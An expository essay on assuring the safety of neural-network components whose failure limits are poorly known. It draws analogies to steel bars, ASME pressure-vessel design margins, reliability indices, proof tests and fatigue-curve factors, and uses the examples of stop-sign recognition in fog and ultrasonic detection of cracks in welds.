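# Safety assurance for machine-learned components whose failure limits are poorly known

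## What a failure load is, and why a neural network's is hard to know

Safety assurance is the engineering work of showing that a system is unlikely enough to hurt people to justify building and running it. Engineers have long done this for boilers, bridges and aircraft, using methods developed to deal with the fact that they rarely know exactly what load will break a particular object. They now face a version of the same problem with learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour is fitted to data rather than written by hand. Most of these are neural networks, which do things like detect obstacles for cars and flag tumours in medical images, and nobody knows precisely under what conditions they stop working.

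In several industries, safety assurance ends in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its writer has to address the points at which the system would fail, and the terms for describing them come from structural engineering.

### A steel bar

When weights hang from a steel bar, their pull is the load on the bar. The bar's resistance is the load it can take before it fails, and its failure load is the load at which it actually fails. The two are nearly the same, but an engineer can learn the failure load only by breaking the bar, so designers have to rely on a resistance estimated from other bars. To allow for error in that estimate, they keep a design margin, which is a required ratio between the resistance and the load allowed in design.

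A bar with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres, made of steel that breaks on average at 500 newtons per square millimetre, has an estimated resistance of 50,000 newtons, the weight of about five tonnes. With an illustrative margin of 2.5 (codes set the real figures), the designer would allow a load of 20,000 newtons, or about two tonnes.

A failure load also depends on what someone has chosen to count as failure. Structural engineers use a boundary called a limit state. In *Principles of limit state design*, by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, this boundary separates a structure's desired states from its adverse ones. Some limit states concern the most a structure can carry, and others concern its normal use. A bar that has stretched until the door beneath it jams has failed in normal use, though it still holds the weight.

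For ordinary structural steel, JCSS's *Probabilistic Model Code, Part 3, Resistance Models* puts the standard deviation of tensile strength at about 4% of the average across all production and about 1% within a single batch. For the bar above, that means 2,000 newtons across production and 500 within a batch, so fewer than one bar in a hundred would break below 45,000 newtons. A margin of 2.5 seems much larger than this variation requires because most of it covers other things, such as overloads, misuse, corrosion or a mistake in the stress calculation.

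Even the scatter figures depend on which steel they cover. Some producers sell steel that failed the tests for a higher grade as a lower grade, and a stock that includes such steel has a wider spread of strengths and a histogram with two peaks. JCSS's *Basis of uncertainty modelling* says more generally that a calculated failure probability is valid only for the population that the figures describe.

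### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Before any test, the buyer of that bar does not know whether it came from a strong batch or a weak one. Breaking a few bars from the delivery would remove most of that uncertainty. The 1% spread between bars within the batch would remain, and breaking more bars would measure that spread more precisely but not reduce it.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, drew a practical distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is epistemic, a lack of knowledge, if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model; otherwise it is aleatory, or random variation. The label therefore depends partly on what someone can find out.

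A levee is a second example, in which the two kinds of uncertainty fall on opposite sides of the comparison between load and resistance. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) treats the highest future water level as random variation and the level that the levee can withstand as lack of knowledge. The levee already has a particular capacity, but nobody has measured it. The paper also treats the statistics of the water level as lack of knowledge, since engineers estimate them from a limited record of floods.

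Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are hard to keep apart in practice. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that engineering calculations still often mix them. They add that where data are poor, a failure probability is at best a range or a spread of possible probabilities.

### The same terms for a neural network

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly feeds in examples with known answers, compares the outputs with those answers, and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the difference. Developers then test the network on examples they held back and report the share it gets right.

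Nobody writes down what a stop sign is for a neural network that learns to recognize one from examples. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) concludes that the data are the specification, and that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the network responds smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs. That assumption is doubtful for some networks.

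Training a network to make fewer errors overall can lead it to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. The network can also learn to rely on accidental patterns in the data. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs whose answers turned out to depend on snow in the background. If the held-back test pictures come from the same collection, they have the same snowy backgrounds, so the system can still score well.

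An average can hide even a complete failure. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) applied a network trained on one steel specimen to images from another. The network scored 73% accuracy but found none of the 128 images that contained flaws. The other 352 images were clean, so labelling every image clean was enough to reach that score.

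Suppose a neural network recognises stop signs from a car's camera, and the load is fog. Testers take a set of pictures, add fog in steps, and record the error rate *e*(*s*) at each severity *s*. Someone must also choose the highest tolerable error rate, *e*max, which is the network's version of a limit state. The failure load is the lowest severity at which *e*(*s*) exceeds *e*max. The same method works for sensor noise or a weakening signal.

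The analogy with the bar is reasonable but loose. A bar breaks at its failure load, whereas a network at its failure load still gets most pictures right, and it was already getting a few wrong in clear air. Since *e*(*s*) is an average over a particular set of signs, another set would give a somewhat different failure load. Unlike the bar, a network is not destroyed by testing, and its copies are identical, which no two steel bars are. Once its numbers are fixed, a network is like the levee in that its failure load for a given set of pictures is not random, but people may not know it.

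Three terms for the conditions of use help engineers say where a failure load matters. The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which the designers intend a component to be used and have assessed it. For a driving system, it might be freeways in daylight and good weather. The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs met in service and those used in training or testing. It can occur when a hospital with many rural patients or military veterans installs an imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital.

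### What engineers do not know

With those terms in place, the ignorance about a network comes apart into three kinds.

One difficulty is knowing how often each condition will occur. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines an acceptably safe system as one that meets its requirements often enough when every input is weighted by its probability of occurring. If condition *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of real use and the network's error rate there is *e*ₖ, the overall failure rate is the sum of *p*ₖ*e*ₖ over all conditions. Burton holds that nobody can ever fully characterise these shares for something as complicated as driving, and that testers who simply count failures in a test set are treating every test input as equally likely.

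Suppose a network errs on one picture in a thousand in clear air and on one in five in dense fog. The same network would fail on about 3 pictures in a thousand if fog makes up 1% of use, and on about 21 in a thousand if fog makes up 10%. A developer who knows only that the share of fog lies between those values can honestly report a range of 3 to 21 failures per thousand, but no single figure. The range comes from a lack of knowledge about how foggy the route is over a year, which a year of weather records would reduce. This is different from the random variation in whether a given morning is foggy.

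Engineers may also not know at what severity the network fails. Tests reduce this lack of knowledge, but slowly. The fog experiment's result applies only to fog, with those signs and that camera. Rain needs its own experiment, and so does rain at dusk with a dirty lens. Ten conditions at five levels each make nearly ten million combinations.

"Severity" may not fit on one scale. It more or less does for the bar, because weight, wind and internal pressure all produce stress, a force per unit of area, so an engineer can combine them and compare the result with the strength of the steel. Fog, glare and sensor noise have no such common unit. The amount by which a condition changes the pixels of a picture is a poor measure of severity, because small changes can cause errors. People have fooled vision systems with adversarial changes, which are alterations chosen to cause an error, and some of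 these are only stickers on a real object. A few stickers can change the pixels less than a passing cloud does.

Some difficult inputs cannot be placed on a scale of severity, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected their data. The National Academies warn that a system in an open environment will meet such new things even inside its operating domain. This lack of knowledge fits what Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, call "ignorance", a separate category for situations in which an analyst cannot meaningfully state even a plausible range, let alone a probability. Collecting more data is the standard remedy for lack of knowledge, but it helps only if the developers have some idea of what to collect.

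Of the three, the missing scale probably undermines structural reasoning the most. A design margin is a ratio of two quantities in the same unit. An engineer can obtain both quantities for fog alone, but there is currently no common unit for "everything the road may bring", so that margin can't be calculated.

### Cracks in pressure-vessel welds

One application of neural networks is finding cracks in ultrasonic scans of the welds in pressure vessels and their piping. A probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the steel and records the echoes. Cracks reflect sound, but so do the edges of the weld and the boundaries between different metals, and a trained analyst normally decides what caused each echo. One reason for trying networks is that the American nuclear industry may run short of certified analysts, according to Elen and colleagues. Another is that the work is tedious. "Most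 of the data doesn't have anything of concern," a researcher at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) told its magazine, the EPRI Journal (2025). A network could therefore get a high average score just by classifying the clean scans correctly.

A missed crack can be deadly. On July 23, 1984, a tower that stripped hydrogen sulfide from propane and butane at a Union Oil refinery near Chicago split beside a repair weld. The explosion and fire killed 17 people. Staff of the US standards institute, NIST, investigated the rupture, and the institute's later *Analysis of the Catastrophic Rupture of a Pressure Vessel* records that the upper 14 metres of the vessel landed a kilometre away. A crack about 800 millimetres long had grown through more than 90% of the wall. The stress in service was only about 10% of the steel's rated strength, so measured by strength alone, the vessel had a margin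 of roughly ten.

Variation between plates does not explain that failure. McHenry, Shives and colleagues (1986), in *Examination of a Pressure Vessel That Ruptured at the Chicago Refinery*, found that the plates met their specification and that the refinery had shut the vessel down every two years to inspect it for corrosion. Their first calculation showed the crack to be stable, because the stress would open its tip by 0.064 millimetres, while samples of the steel tore at an opening of at least 0.17 millimetres. They then charged fresh samples with hydrogen, as years of service had done to the vessel, and those tore at between 0.064 and 0.096 millimetres. More of the usual strength tests would have confirmed the usual strength without showing what hydrogen was doing to the steel, so even metal can fail because of a change that nobody is measuring.

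Similar vessels also had cracks. In *Potentially Hazardous Amine Absorber Pressure Vessels Used in Refinery Processing*, a memorandum to regional officials of the US workplace safety agency, Miles (1986) passed on early results from a survey that found cracks in about 60% of 24 such vessels. Miles also called for effective ways of finding the cracks.

Human inspectors miss cracks too. *Notable Failures in Nondestructive Testing* (Cumblidge, 2013), a presentation from the US nuclear regulator, describes a crack in a pipe weld at the Duane Arnold plant that inspections missed in 1999 and 2005. When an inspection found it in 2007, it ran 74% of the way through the wall. The 2005 inspectors had an approved procedure but used the wrong couplant, the substance that carries sound from the probe into the metal. The scan was poor and showed the crack only faintly, and nobody reported it. At the North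 Anna plant, an ultrasonic inspection missed five flaws in one weld, and workers found two of them only when they machined the surface and water leaked out. According to *Final Assessment of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (Anderson, Diaz and colleagues, 2014), the weld had a pronounced outer taper, which the industry's blind tests for inspectors did not include.

A faint echo is a load on the person or network reading the scan, and an untested taper is a distribution shift. A network doing this job would face both. Its developers would not know how often poor scans and odd shapes occur across a fleet of plants, or how faint an echo can get before the network starts to miss cracks. They would also have no common unit for comparing a faint echo with an odd shape. The plant's owner would still have to decide whether to rely on the network. What can anyone justifiably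 claim about a learned component when neither its operating conditions nor its breaking point is well known?

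## Design margins in pressure and structural codes

Nineteenth-century boiler makers were in a similar position, because they did not know how hard owners would run a boiler or what pressure would burst it. James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he campaigned against anything higher as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other makers soon built high-pressure engines. The US Commissioner of Patents later estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 had killed 2,562 people.

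Those figures appear in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a 1992 paper by the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, which IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021. Makers fitted boilers with safety valves and with lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. According to Leveson, this was because engineers did not yet understand what happened inside a boiler and because they had designed for careful operators. Actual operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. Britain began to enforce high standards late in the nineteenth century. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States.

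Leveson thought software was at about the same stage. In N-version programming, for example, separate teams write the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where copies of a part can outvote one that fails at random. But programs fail because of design mistakes, and several experiments had cast doubt on the assumption that separate teams make independent mistakes. Like the lead plug, the safeguard depended on a theory of failure that nobody had properly checked. Leveson advised keeping designs simple and adding complexity slowly. A Canadian reactor shutdown program of about 6,000 lines was simple enough for engineers to verify, but a British one of 100,000 lines was not.

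### From a strength to a wall thickness

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write standard rules for boilers and other pressure vessels. The foreword to ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1943) gives the aim as "reasonably certain protection of life and property", with a margin for deterioration in service. Those rules were Section VIII of what is now the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. Division 1 of that section covers ordinary vessels, and Division 2 has alternative rules that allow thinner walls but require more work.

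The main calculation is short. Imagine slicing a cylindrical vessel in half lengthwise. The pressure *P* pushes the halves apart with a force of 2*PR* for each unit of length, where *R* is the inside radius. Two strips of wall, each of thickness *t*, hold them together, so the stress in the wall is *PR*/*t*. If the designer may allow a stress of at most *S*, the wall has to be at least *PR*/*S* thick. Division 1 adds two corrections:

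*t* = *PR* / (*SE* − 0.6*P*)

The 0.6*P* allows for uneven stress through the wall. *E* is the joint efficiency, which is higher for better and more thoroughly inspected welds. It is 1 for a good butt weld radiographed along its full length, and 0.7 for the same kind of weld without radiography.

The design margin is built into the allowable stress, *S*. According to *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022), Division 1 limits *S* at ordinary temperatures to the lower of two values: the tensile strength divided by 3.5, or two-thirds of the yield strength. Tensile strength is the most stress the steel can carry before it breaks, and yield strength is the stress at which it starts to stretch permanently. These limits are from the 2021 edition. ASME publishes a new edition every two years, and designers have to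 use the one in force.

For example, a vessel might have a radius of 1,000 mm and a design pressure of 2 megapascals (MPa), about 20 times atmospheric pressure. If the steel has a specified minimum tensile strength of 485 MPa, *S* is about 138 MPa. With *E* at 1, the wall must be 2,000 / (138 − 1.2) = 14.6 mm thick. Without the radiographs, it would have to be 21 mm. The stress in the 14.6 mm wall would reach 485 MPa at a pressure of about 7 MPa, so the estimated bursting pressure is about 3.5 times the design pressure.

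That figure is rough, because as steel stretches, the wall gets thinner and the steel hardens by an amount that varies from one steel to another. Lower and colleagues note that the Code has no rules for calculating a burst pressure, so nobody can use it to work out a particular vessel's true margin. They cite burst tests from the 1970s at the University of Kansas on vessels of three steels, designed to Division 2 when its divisor was 3. The calculated margins ranged from about 2.8 for a stainless steel that hardens a lot to about 3.2 for a high-strength steel that hardens little. Pressure-vessel designers therefore don't know the exact failure load either, but they can estimate it easily, and tests have shown the estimate to be about right.

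The margin applies only to the stated conditions, whatever the divisor. The vessel's owner must specify the pressures, temperatures and other loads it will meet, and the designer keeps the stresses within limits for those. If the real loads or surroundings are worse, Lower and colleagues write, compliance does not guarantee even the Code's minimum margin of 1.5 against plastic collapse, in which the steel gives way and keeps stretching. They also list eight ways a vessel can fail. Dividing the tensile strength by 3.5 directly addresses bursting, but not buckling, which depends on shape and stiffness, or stress corrosion, in which a chemical that otherwise barely attacks the metal cracks it under tension. Hydrogen had made the Chicago tower's strength margin of about ten irrelevant.

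### Why the divisor fell

Section VIII once set allowable stress by dividing tensile strength by 5. With that divisor, the vessel above would have needed a wall 20.9 mm thick. A divisor of 4 reduces the thickness to 16.7 mm, and a divisor of 3.5 reduces it to 14.6 mm.

Engineers disagree about when the design margin fell from 5 to 4. In the Eng-Tips forum thread *ASME SEC VIII Div 1 & 2 Allowable stress criteria history*, DK44 suggested 1980, and others replied that this was decades too late. One credited a wartime Code Case, a special ruling that allowed a margin of 4 to save steel if the maker met extra requirements. Another objected that the 1943 edition still set the allowable stress for several materials at one-fifth of their strength, and traced the 4 to a separate 1934 code that ASME wrote jointly with the American Petroleum Institute and merged with its own in the early 1950s. The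 two accounts may not conflict, since a Code Case is an alternative to the printed rules and could have allowed 4 while the printed tables still used 5. The 1950s is the better-supported date for the ordinary rules, because the Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) also gives it.

The later change is better documented. According to the Welding Research Council, Division 1 lowered its design factor from 4 to 3.5 on July 1, 1999, after two Code Cases had already allowed it. The limit based on yield strength did not change. The justification in the council's bulletin drew on burst tests, failure records, better materials, advances in welding and inspection, and comparison with other countries' codes. The Hendrix Group, a firm that publishes a newsletter on the subject, likewise attributed the change to about half a century of progress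 in steelmaking, welding, inspection and the understanding of fracture. Some forum members gave a more commercial reason, that American vessels had become much thicker than European ones. Both explanations could be true, but a forum is weak evidence of a committee's motives.

According to the same thread, Division 2 went further in 2007 by lowering its divisor to 2.4 from the 3 it had used since its first publication in 1968. Since 2017 the division has had two classes, with a divisor of 3 for Class 1 and 2.4 for Class 2. The table applies each rule to the vessel above, with an assumed yield strength of 260 MPa. It uses the Division 1 formula throughout because Division 2's formula gives almost the same thickness here.

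| Rules | Tensile strength divided by | Limit from tensile strength (MPa) | Limit from yield strength (MPa) | Wall (mm) | Rough burst pressure (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1 | 3.5 | 138 | 173 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| Division 2, Class 1 | 3.0 | 161 | 173 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Division 2, Class 2 | 2.4 | 202 | 173 | 11.6 | 5.6 |

In Class 2 the yield strength governs, so the designer can't use the full 202 MPa, and the ratio of burst pressure to design pressure is 2.8 instead of 2.4. Yield strength governs in Class 2 whenever it is below 62.5% of the steel's tensile strength, and in Division 1 only when it is below about 43%, as it is in some soft stainless steels.

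Division 2 allows a wall a fifth thinner than Division 1 does, but it requires the owner and designer to find out more about the vessel. Designers using Division 1 work mostly from formulas. The alternative is design by analysis, in which the designer calculates stresses in detail, including those around nozzles and other changes of shape. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors dates this method to ASME's nuclear rules of about 1964, and ASME (1969) published criteria for using it under both those rules and Division 2. Detailed analysis can plausibly justify a smaller design factor, because part of a larger factor covers stresses that nobody has calculated.

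The owner of a Division 2 vessel must also write a specification that lists the site, the operating conditions, the materials, the expected fatigue life and every combination of loads. A qualified engineer must certify the specification for any Class 2 vessel, but for a Class 1 vessel only if the specification supplies the data for a fatigue analysis. Division 2 has its own rules for fatigue and for fracture toughness, a steel's resistance to tearing at a flaw. The fatigue rules apply separate factors to stress and to the number of cycles.

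Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare report that the same code used a factor of 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers, although a nuclear failure would be far worse. Heating boilers had the larger factor because they get fewer quality checks. The size of a factor is therefore a poor guide to how safe something is, since it partly reflects how much the people who chose it expected not to know.

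### The reliability index

A ratio of strength to load also leaves out how much each varies. Van der Merwe (2011) points out that a safety factor of 2 means the average support is twice as strong as the average load, but does not make the design twice as likely to be stable. The chance of failure depends on how often an unusually weak part carries an unusually heavy load.

Suppose that the resistance *R* of a beam averages 350 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 35, and that the heaviest load *S* it meets in its life averages 200, with a standard deviation of 30. (*S* is the usual letter for load in this calculation and has nothing to do with the allowable stress above.) The beam fails if *R* − *S* is negative. That difference averages 150. If resistance and load are independent, its standard deviation is √(35² + 30²), or about 46. The reliability index is the number of standard deviations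 between the average difference and zero:

β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²) = 150 / 46.1 = 3.25

Here μ is an average and σ is a standard deviation. If both quantities follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance of a result more than 3.25 standard deviations below average is about 6 in 10,000.

If the spread of the load doubles to 60, β falls to 150 / 69.5 = 2.16 and the failure probability rises to about 0.015, roughly 27 times what it was. An engineer who looked only at the ratio of average strength to average load would see no change, because it is still 1.75.

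Most designers of buildings and bridges never calculate β. Their codes give them partial factors, with separate ones for resistance and load. In the format that *Reliability Requirements* describes, the designer divides a characteristic resistance by one factor, multiplies a characteristic load by another, and checks that the first result is at least as large as the second. A characteristic value is a deliberately cautious one, such as the strength that 95% of beams exceed. For the beam above, that strength is 292, and the load with only a 5% chance of being exceeded is 249. With illustrative factors of 1.05 for resistance and 1.1 for load, the factored resistance is 278 and the factored load is 274, so the beam just passes. If the spread of the load doubles, the ratio of average resistance to average load stays the same, but the characteristic load rises to 299 and the factored load to 329,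 so the beam fails the check.

Code writers choose safety factors to reach a required reliability across a range of designs, using general assumptions about how uncertain the loads and strengths are. A particular beam may be safer or less safe than the target. Its designer can use a simple check, but relies on the code writers having had good enough data about beams in general.

### Proof tests and relief valves

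A proof test loads the finished vessel beyond its design load to see whether it holds, whereas a factor or an index can be calculated without testing the vessel itself. Division 1 requires a water test at no less than 1.3 times the maximum working pressure, and higher if the steel will be weaker at its service temperature. For the vessel above, that is 2.6 MPa. If the vessel holds, its failure pressure under those conditions was above 2.6 MPa, despite any mistakes in the design, steel or welding. The test does not show how far above, or whether the vessel would still hold next year, when a crack may have grown.

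Lower and colleagues describe the main purpose of this test more modestly, as checking for leaks. The test can also reveal gross distortion, a possible sign of a design error, poor material or a bad weld, and the inspector may reject a vessel that has visibly changed shape. The 1992 edition required a test at 1.5 times the working pressure. The allowable stress was lower then, so the test stressed the wall to about 37% of its tensile strength, the same as today.

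A harsher test shows the value of a lower bound more clearly. The first beam has a failure probability of 6 in 10,000. If its makers loaded every beam to 300 before selling it, about 8% would break and be lost. The failure probability among the survivors would be about 2 in 100,000, some thirty times lower, provided that the test did no damage and nothing weakened the beams later. Nearly all of the original risk came from weak beams, which the test would remove without the makers having to find out why they were weak.

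A relief valve limits the load instead. In a common type, a spring holds a disc shut against the pressure in the vessel. When the pressure overcomes the spring, the disc lifts and lets steam or gas out. The 1943 edition required valves to open at or below the maximum working pressure and to release enough to keep the pressure from rising more than 10% above that maximum. For the vessel above, the ceiling would be 2.2 MPa. If the valve works, the pressure stays below the ceiling even when a control fails or an operator makes a mistake, so the designer doesn't have to estimate how often either happens. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, classifies the valve as negative feedback, a mechanism that shuts down or relieves a process when something goes wrong.

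A safety valve protects a vessel only if it works, and one of the problems Leveson describes with early valves is that people could easily disable them. By 1943 the rules required makers to build and install valves in a way that made this difficult. A valve also responds only to pressure, so it would not have opened at Chicago, where the danger was a crack growing at normal pressure.

### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

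*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper on the statistics of structural safety, argues that nobody should use a plain safety factor. Resistance and load both vary, so their ratio varies too, and no single value of it has much engineering meaning. The paper instead proposes the probability of failure as the only rational measure of safety.

Hansson, a philosopher of technology, argues that safety factors have to cover more than variation in loads and materials. In standard accounts, they protect against five things: loads higher than expected, materials worse than expected, errors in the theory of how the object fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe the first two with probabilities. The other three are ways the calculation itself could be wrong, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for that.

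Even the first two cause trouble at the extremes. Test data are often too few to show which of several curves a strength follows, and curves that agree in the middle can differ widely in their tails. The safer a design is meant to be, the more its calculated failure probability depends on the choice of curve. For the beam above, replacing the normal curves with lognormal ones, which are skewed towards high values, only raises the failure probability from 6 in 10,000 to 8. But with an average strength of 450, the normal curves give about 3 failures in 100 million and the lognormal ones about 56. The averages and spreads are the same for both kinds of curve, and an engineer with a few dozen test results could not tell which answer was right.

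Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars per life they were expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit them anyway, because the calculation might be wrong. Someone who prefers probabilities could answer that the engineer has put a higher probability on an error than the analyst did, and should write that number down. Vrouwenvelder takes a similar position in *Reliability based structural design*, arguing that an approach that treats probabilities as degrees of belief should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, although in practice engineers also use other safety concepts. The disagreement is about whether a probability that the theory is wrong would mean anything. If that probability is only a guess, the final probability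 of sinking can't be more trustworthy than the guess.

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need both. In their view, probabilistic analysis is most useful for setting priorities and comparing the effects of safety measures. In most applications, too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell regard a safety factor as a method for reaching a decision, not a standard for what makes the decision right. People use such rules partly because the rules are simple and partly because people can't, or won't, wait for better data.

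Doorn and Hansson's conclusion seems right for pressure vessels, but the factor of 3.5 came from experience rather than a theory of unknown failure mechanisms. The committee lowered the factor from 5 to 4 and then to 3.5, and it had burst tests and decades of failure records to consult before the last step. That evidence covers vessels made from listed materials by qualified welders, under stated loads. For a new kind of component without such evidence, there would be no basis for choosing 3.5.

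## Fatigue curves, accumulated damage and inspection intervals

A factor of 3.5 on strength covers a load applied once. Steel can also fail by fatigue, in which repeated loads crack it even though each is too small to do so alone. A vessel that would hold three times its design pressure today may still leak after thousands of ordinary startups and shutdowns. The parts of a reactor that contain its hot water expand and contract slightly as the plant heats up and cools down. They typically go through a few thousand such cycles over the design life, and seldom more than 100,000. Section III of the ASME code, which covers nuclear components, requires designers to check that the parts can withstand the expected number of cycles.

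### From polished rods to a design curve

The check relies on a fatigue curve, a graph of how many cycles a material survives at each level of stress or strain. Strain is the proportion by which a load stretches the metal. To make a fatigue curve, a laboratory cuts and polishes small steel rods, often less than a centimetre across. A machine repeatedly stretches and squeezes each rod by a fixed percentage until the force needed to stretch it has dropped by a quarter. By then the rod usually has a crack about 3 mm deep. The laboratory repeats the test at other strains and fits a curve through the middle of the results.

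For carbon steel in air at room temperature, Chopra and Shack (1999), in *Methods for Incorporating Effects of LWR Coolant Environment*, fitted this curve:

ln *N* = 6.564 − 1.975 ln(ε − 0.113)

Here *N* is the number of cycles and ε is the strain amplitude (half the full swing) in per cent. At 0.3% the rods last about 19,400 cycles on average. As the strain amplitude falls towards 0.113%, the life given by the formula rises without limit.

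Section III's committee derived its design curves from mean curves of this kind. It corrected them for any steady pull on the metal, then reduced each point by a factor of 2 on stress or 20 on cycles, whichever was more conservative. The table applies those factors to the carbon steel curve without the correction.

| Strain amplitude | Mean life of rods (cycles) | Mean life divided by 20 | Mean life at twice the strain | Design life |
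|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,600 | 230 | 900 | 230 |
| 0.3% | 19,400 | 970 | 2,900 | 970 |
| 0.15% | 477,000 | 24,000 | 19,400 | 19,400 |
| 0.12% | 12.8 million | 640,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 |

At large strains, the factor of 20 sets the design life. Near the flat end of the curve, a small change in strain changes the life greatly, so the factor of 2 sets the design life instead. In the last row, the factor of 2 divides the life by about 300.

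### Where the 20 came from

*Review of the Margins for ASME Code Fatigue Design Curve*, a 2003 report by Argonne National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concludes that the code's factor of 20 on fatigue life is hardly a safety margin. The 20 is the product of 2.0 for scatter in the data, 2.5 for size, and 4.0 for surface finish and atmosphere. Real components come from many batches of steel, are bigger than the polished test rods, and have rougher surfaces, and each difference shortens their lives. The report therefore calls the 20, and the code's factor of 2 on stress, "adjustment factors", which turn a result for a polished rod into a reasonable estimate for a component. An engineer who divides by 20 and then claims to have 20 times the life needed has counted the same factor twice. A similar gap separates a neural network's test scores from its performance in the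 field.

Some of the factor of 20 may still be spare. In 1999 Chopra and Shack suggested that perhaps a quarter of the factors was a true margin in a harmless environment. Tests on whole components gave results that varied widely. Piping elbows and tees typically lasted at least 40 times as long as the Code's calculation required, and in one case 2,500 times, but much of that came from cautious rules for calculating stress rather than from the curve. When the Southwest Research Institute cycled the pressure in steel vessels 0.91 metres across, cracks 5 mm deep appeared only slightly later than the design curve predicted. In other laboratories' tests, some pipe welds, including flawed ones, leaked earlier than predicted, which left them none of the factor of 20.

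These component tests appear in NRC's *Effect of LWR Coolant Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials*, a 2014 draft in which the researchers also worked out the factor again from a larger collection of data. They gave each cause a range:

| Cause | Original factor | Range in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Material variability and scatter | 2.0 | 2.1–2.8 |
| Size | 2.5 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Surface finish | 4.0 | 1.5–3.5 |
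| Loading history | not included | 1.0–2.0 |
| Product | 20 | 3.15–27.4 |

The draft has 4.7 as the lowest product, but its own minima multiply to 3.15.

The material factors are 2.8 for carbon steel, 2.3 for stainless steel and 2.1 for low-alloy steel. These are 95/95 bounds, meaning they cover at least 95% of the population with 95% statistical confidence. Size matters much less than the original committee assumed. A larger polished rod has more surface on which a crack can start, but a rough surface already has many places for cracks to start, so greater size shortens the life of a component with an ordinary machined finish only a little more. The old factors for size and finish therefore partly overlapped. But the original factor of 20 made no allowance for loads of varying size.

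Multiplying the four maxima gives 27.4, the factor for a component with poor steel, the worst size effect, the roughest surface and the worst loading history all at once. To find out how often such combinations occur, the researchers ran 25,000 simulations for each material. Each simulation drew a value for every cause from a lognormal distribution, with the ends of the ranges for size, finish and loading as the 5th and 95th percentiles. A factor of 10.2 was enough for 95% of the simulated carbon steel components, 9.6 for stainless steel and 9.0 for low-alloy steel. These factors are far below 27.4 because independent variations are rarely all at their worst together, which is also why the spread of the beam's safety margin was √(35² + 30²) rather than 35 + 30.

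The researchers nevertheless used a factor of 12, which they had chosen in a 2007 version, because they wanted more test data before reducing it to 10. They admitted that the 95% coverage target was arbitrary, but a factor of 10.1 to 11.5 would have been enough to cover 98%. The curve marks the appearance of a small crack rather than a rupture, so leaving 5% of components uncovered is less reckless than it may sound for a nuclear plant. A study for the Pressure Vessel Research Council had recommended keeping both of the old factors, 2 and 20, because there were too many unknowns. The simulations don't really resolve that objection, since they include only causes that somebody has already listed and measured.

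### Hot water

The factor of 20 did not cover the effects of reactor coolant, and the rods had been tested dry. The original list included "atmosphere", but according to the 2003 NRC report, this referred to the difference between factory air and an air-conditioned laboratory.

Later tests in hot water gave much shorter lives. *Effect of LWR Water Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials* (Chopra and Stevens, 2018), the final version of the NRC study, reports that the water shortened life by a factor of up to about 12 for stainless steels, 3 for nickel-chromium-iron alloys and 17 for carbon and low-alloy steels. If a component needs a factor of 10 for its size, finish and other differences, and another 17 for the water, the combined factor is 170, so dividing the test life by 20 is far from enough.

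Chopra and Shack listed five conditions that must all hold for water to cause the worst reductions in the fatigue life of carbon and low-alloy steels. The strain, the temperature, the oxygen dissolved in the water and the sulfur in the steel must all be above certain levels, and the metal must stretch slowly. If any one of these conditions is missing, the water shortens life by less than half. Engineers who started from harmless conditions and changed them one at a time would therefore have seen very little effect until they changed the last one. There is also no single worst water to test in, because more oxygen is worse for carbon steel, while stainless steel does worse in water with almost none.

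Engineers correct for this with an environmental factor, *F*en, which is the fatigue life in room-temperature air divided by the fatigue life in the water. The formulas for *F*en depend on the metal, the temperature, the dissolved oxygen and the strain rate, and for some metals also on the metal's sulfur content.

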